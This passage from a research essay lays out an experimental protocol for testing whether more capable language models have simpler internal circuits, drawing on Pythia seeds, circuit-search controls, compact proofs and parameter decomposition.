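| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | Checkpoints of larger models | Few sizes |
| DataDecide | 4M to 1B | Equal size, different data | Most repeated runs stop a quarter of the way |
| open-sci-ref | 0.13B to 1.7B | Equal size, different data or amount of text | Few sizes |
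| Gemstones | 50M to 2B | Width against depth, equal loss | Only three shapes at the larger sizes |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Features in larger models | Size and amount of text both vary |
| Qwen3, Qwen3.5 (dense models only) | 1.7B to 27B | Features, similar sizes across generations | No checkpoints from training |

Pythia is the best model family to start with because it has the most repeated training runs, and researchers can train dictionaries for its small models with fairly little compute.

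### Tasks and prompts

The experiment needs some tasks that all the models do equally well, such as copying a sequence or making a verb agree with its subject. Tigges and colleagues found that every Pythia model except the weakest ended up about equally good at tasks like these. But these tasks may be so easy that a stronger model's mechanism couldn't be simpler than a weaker one's.

Tasks where cues usually work but sometimes mislead should be more informative. For example, "France is larger than Kyrgyzstan, whose capital is" should produce "Bishkek", but a model that relies on the word "France" may answer "Paris". Researchers could find the circuits on ordinary prompts about capitals, then use misleading prompts to check which models rely on cues. If the small model doesn't rely on them, researchers can't use the task to test whether a stronger model replaces cues with a concept.

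Tasks that only larger models can do show how much new machinery an ability requires. Small models have no circuit for these tasks, so comparing them with larger models can't show that anything got simpler. Among the models that can do such a task, researchers can still check whether the best ones use less machinery. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, follow different trends from the easy ones they studied.

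### A protocol

1. Write 500 prompts per task. Keep those that every model in the comparison answers correctly by a clear margin, and set half aside for testing.
2. Rank the edges by estimated importance with a gradient-based method, which takes the same number of passes through a model of any size. Repeat part of the work with ACDC, which is slower but tests edges directly. Two methods can find very different circuits, so a trend should count only if both show it.
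3. Find the smallest circuit that reaches 85 per cent faithfulness on the test prompts, then do the same for 95 per cent. Keep exactly the selected edges, as in the strict test that Makou and colleagues used.
4. Let the search run up to the whole model. Tigges and colleagues began theirs with a limit of 5 per cent of the edges. In the smallest Pythia model in the copying study, that would be 66 edges, while its copying circuit had 409.
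5. Repeat each search on three fresh samples of prompts and use the median size.
6. Do all of this for heads and MLPs, for neurons, and for features from matched dictionaries.
7. Report the number of edges, the share of the model's edges and the number of bits needed to specify them. Also report the size without the parts that circuits for unrelated tasks share.

The comparison takes 4,500 searches for each kind of unit, with three searches for every combination of six tasks, five sizes, ten seeds and five checkpoints. All the models have at most 410 million parameters.

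The ten seeds matter more than the repeated searches, because three searches in one model can't show how another training run would have turned out. In van der Wal and colleagues' models, runs that were identical except for their seed agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters also had sudden spikes in loss and ended up with unusual accuracy, so researchers should decide whether to exclude them before looking at the circuits.

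If circuit sizes vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 per cent, an experiment with ten seeds per model size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent difference in circuit size between two models. With three seeds per model size, the difference would have to be about 46 per cent to have the same chance of being detected. Much of the existing evidence comes from one training run per model size, which gives no estimate of the variation between seeds.

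### Controls

Researchers should also run the circuit search on untrained models and on prompts paired with the wrong answers. If it finds small circuits there, the search itself is creating them, as in Drori's nonsense task. Dravid and colleagues used similar controls for recurring neurons.

Li and Subramani check that a circuit matters for its task by comparing the damage from removing it with the damage from removing the same number of heads and MLPs chosen at random. This comparison corrects for the harm that any removal does.

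Researchers who find no difference also have to show that their method could have found one. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue meant copying a token from the prompt and another meant answering from memorised pairs. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules, then checked that their method detected the difference.

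The modular addition network would be a good test of a complexity measure, because it loses its memorised answers late in training. Researchers shouldn't trust a measure on Pythia if it doesn't give the final network a lower complexity score than the same network in the middle of training.

### Testing legibility

Researchers could measure legibility by giving a person or another language model a description of a circuit and asking them to predict what the studied model will do on new prompts. Many ordinary prompts would be useless for this, because anyone can guess, without knowing how the model works, that it will name Paris as the capital of France. The test should use prompts on which the studied model sometimes fails, or ask what happens when one part of the circuit is removed.

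Every description should have the same maximum length, and the judges shouldn't know which model it comes from. A second group should make the same predictions without a description. The improvement in accuracy from having a description is a better measure than raw accuracy, since a stronger model may be easier to predict because it makes fewer mistakes.

### What each explanation predicts

The table covers most of Olah's possible causes and two other possibilities: that circuit size depends on architecture, and that there is no real trend. The predictions are about the mechanism for a fixed task that all the models can do.

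| Explanation | Later checkpoints of one model | Larger model, equal loss | Same size, better data | Wider instead of deeper, equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | Simpler | No change | Simpler | No change on most tasks, more complex on those with many steps |
| Superposition | Neurons the same or more crowded, same features | Cleaner neurons, same features | Neurons the same or more crowded, same features | Less interference in the stream, more crowded neurons, same features |
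| Overfitting | Simpler while the text is new, more complex if it repeats | More complex | Simpler if there are fewer duplicates | No change |
| Architecture | No change | Follows the number of layers and heads | No change | Smaller circuit |
| No effect | No change | No change | No change | No change |

If overfitting makes mechanisms more complex, the larger of two models with equal loss should have the more complex mechanism, because it has more room to memorise and has seen less text. Researchers could test this further with Pythia, because a second version of the suite was trained on the same collection with duplicates removed.

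The row for limited capability assumes that it doesn't matter how a model becomes more capable. Olah's original idea was more specific. He suggested that a small model has no room for the right concept. If so, more training might not help, and a larger model could have simpler mechanisms even at equal loss. Superposition also predicts cleaner neurons in the larger model, so researchers need to count features to tell the two explanations apart.

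### A result that would count against the hypothesis

Suppose researchers study a task in two sizes of Pythia and get the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Connections in the circuit | 160M, end of training | 410M, same loss | 410M, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neurons | 800 | 560 | 580 |
| Between features | 300 | 290 | 305 |

The circuit has 800 connections between neurons in the smaller finished model and 580 in the larger one, a fall of 28 per cent. The whole fall happens between the first two columns, where the loss is the same. The circuit doesn't shrink from the second column to the third, as the larger model gets better. If we compared only the two finished models, we would miss this and might conclude that the more capable model is simpler.

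Excluding the two unusual seeds leaves eight for the larger model. If the change from the second column to the third varies across these seeds with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 9 per cent to a rise of 16 per cent. Researchers who had said in advance that only a fall of at least 20 per cent would matter could then rule out a fall that large.

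The number of connections between features hardly changes anywhere, which counts against Olah's version too. The larger model seems to store the same features more cleanly, as superposition predicts. If limited capability were the cause, the feature counts might instead be 300, 295 and 210.

This result would be convincing only if the small model relied on cues to begin with and the comparison with better data gave the same result. It would also cover only models with at most 410 million parameters, and a larger model might still switch from cues to concepts.

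### Could proofs provide a stricter measure?

A circuit's faithfulness is an average over the prompts and replacement values that researchers choose. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an explanation of a model to prove a guarantee about its accuracy on every possible input, and a better explanation allows a shorter proof.

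The models are transformers with one attention head and no MLP. Each reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

The proof that requires no understanding runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. This takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average. A shorter proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, which is enough, in a model of this kind, to give a guarantee for the rest. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly 4 million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. Proofs that use more of the explanation take about $2^{21}$ operations, but the best one Gross and colleagues list guarantees only 70.2 per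 cent.

This suggests measuring a model's complexity by the length of the shortest proof that guarantees, for example, 90 per cent of the model's real accuracy. This measure would be stricter than ablation because a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of a model behave as badly as possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that it also tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

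But a wider model has bigger matrices, so its proof takes more operations even if its mechanism is the same. Gross and colleagues' count of unexplained dimensions may allow a fairer comparison. It is the number of values that someone who accepts the explanation would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully. The count is about a billion for the proof that checks every input, 16,000 for the proof that needs $2^{25}$ operations, and 8,000 for the best of the shorter proofs.

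The method is far from working on a language model. The explanation of each matrix has small errors that compound, and the worst-case error grows much faster than the real one. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices separately, the guarantee became worthless, although the error in the matrices' product was small. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice. The shortest proof found so far also gives only an upper limit on a model's complexity, since it may be long only because researchers don't fully understand the model.

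Toy models could still provide a first test. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models with different seeds, and another 604 on lists of other lengths. Repeating this with models of different widths would show whether wider ones allow shorter proofs of the same guarantee.

### Counting pieces of the parameters

Parameter decomposition is closer to being usable. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces,

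$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{T},$$

where each piece responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. A second network estimates which pieces matter at each token. Training pushes that number down while requiring that the model's predictions stay about the same when any combination of the other pieces is removed. To enforce this, the procedure searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

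Without that requirement, one could invent a separate piece for every training example and call the collection the mechanism. Each example would then need only one piece, but the collection would be a lookup table that does not explain how the model works.

Their model ended up with 9,972 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Specifying which 205 takes about 1,440 bits. One decomposition therefore measures both the model's total complexity and how much of the model is used at once, and researchers could check whether the first rises with scale while the second falls. A piece can span several attention heads, so researchers don't have to treat each head as a unit. The method also seems less prone than dictionaries to splitting one feature into many, so the result should depend less on how many pieces researchers allow.

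This comparison faces three obstacles. First, when the model uses only the pieces that matter, it performs as it did after about 12 per cent of its training, which means that much of its ability depends on parts the count leaves out. Second, the decomposition fails under a long search for removals that damage the model's predictions. After 20 steps of such a search, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 (in KL divergence, which is zero if they are identical), and after 320 steps by 40.2. Third, a model with fewer pieces isn't simpler if each piece does more, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of how simple a single piece is.

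Their model has 67 million parameters, about the same as one of the five sizes that van der Wal and colleagues trained ten times each. So it looks feasible to decompose the models with 14, 31 and 70 million parameters, if researchers match the decompositions by the share of training compute they recover.

### What only the large AI companies can test

The most carefully controlled public models are small. DataDecide stops at 1 billion parameters, open-sci-ref at 1.7 billion and Gemstones at 2 billion. Pythia goes up to 12 billion, and the largest dense Gemma and Qwen models with released dictionaries have 27 billion. The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable, and their weights are closed. Mechanisms might become simpler only at a level of capability above that of the public models, in which case every public experiment could find no effect even though the hypothesis is true.

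A company could test this without releasing its best model. Developers commonly train a series of smaller models with the same recipe before a large one, to predict the large model's performance. Such a series is almost exactly what the experiment needs, because the models differ in size but share their data and design. The company could test each model on a public set of tasks, using a fixed protocol, and publish the loss, the size of each circuit, its faithfulness and the results of the controls. It could give model sizes as ratios to keep the parameter counts secret. Even then, the results would be more informative than Anthropic's comparison of features shared between languages, which covered two models and didn't give their sizes.

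The most useful additions would be checkpoints matched by loss and a distilled model paired with an otherwise identical model trained without distillation. A company would also need to commit to the tasks and thresholds before seeing the results, and ideally let an outside group run the code, since it would be measuring its own models with tools that few others could check. Releasing the weights of the smaller models would let anyone repeat the measurements on them.
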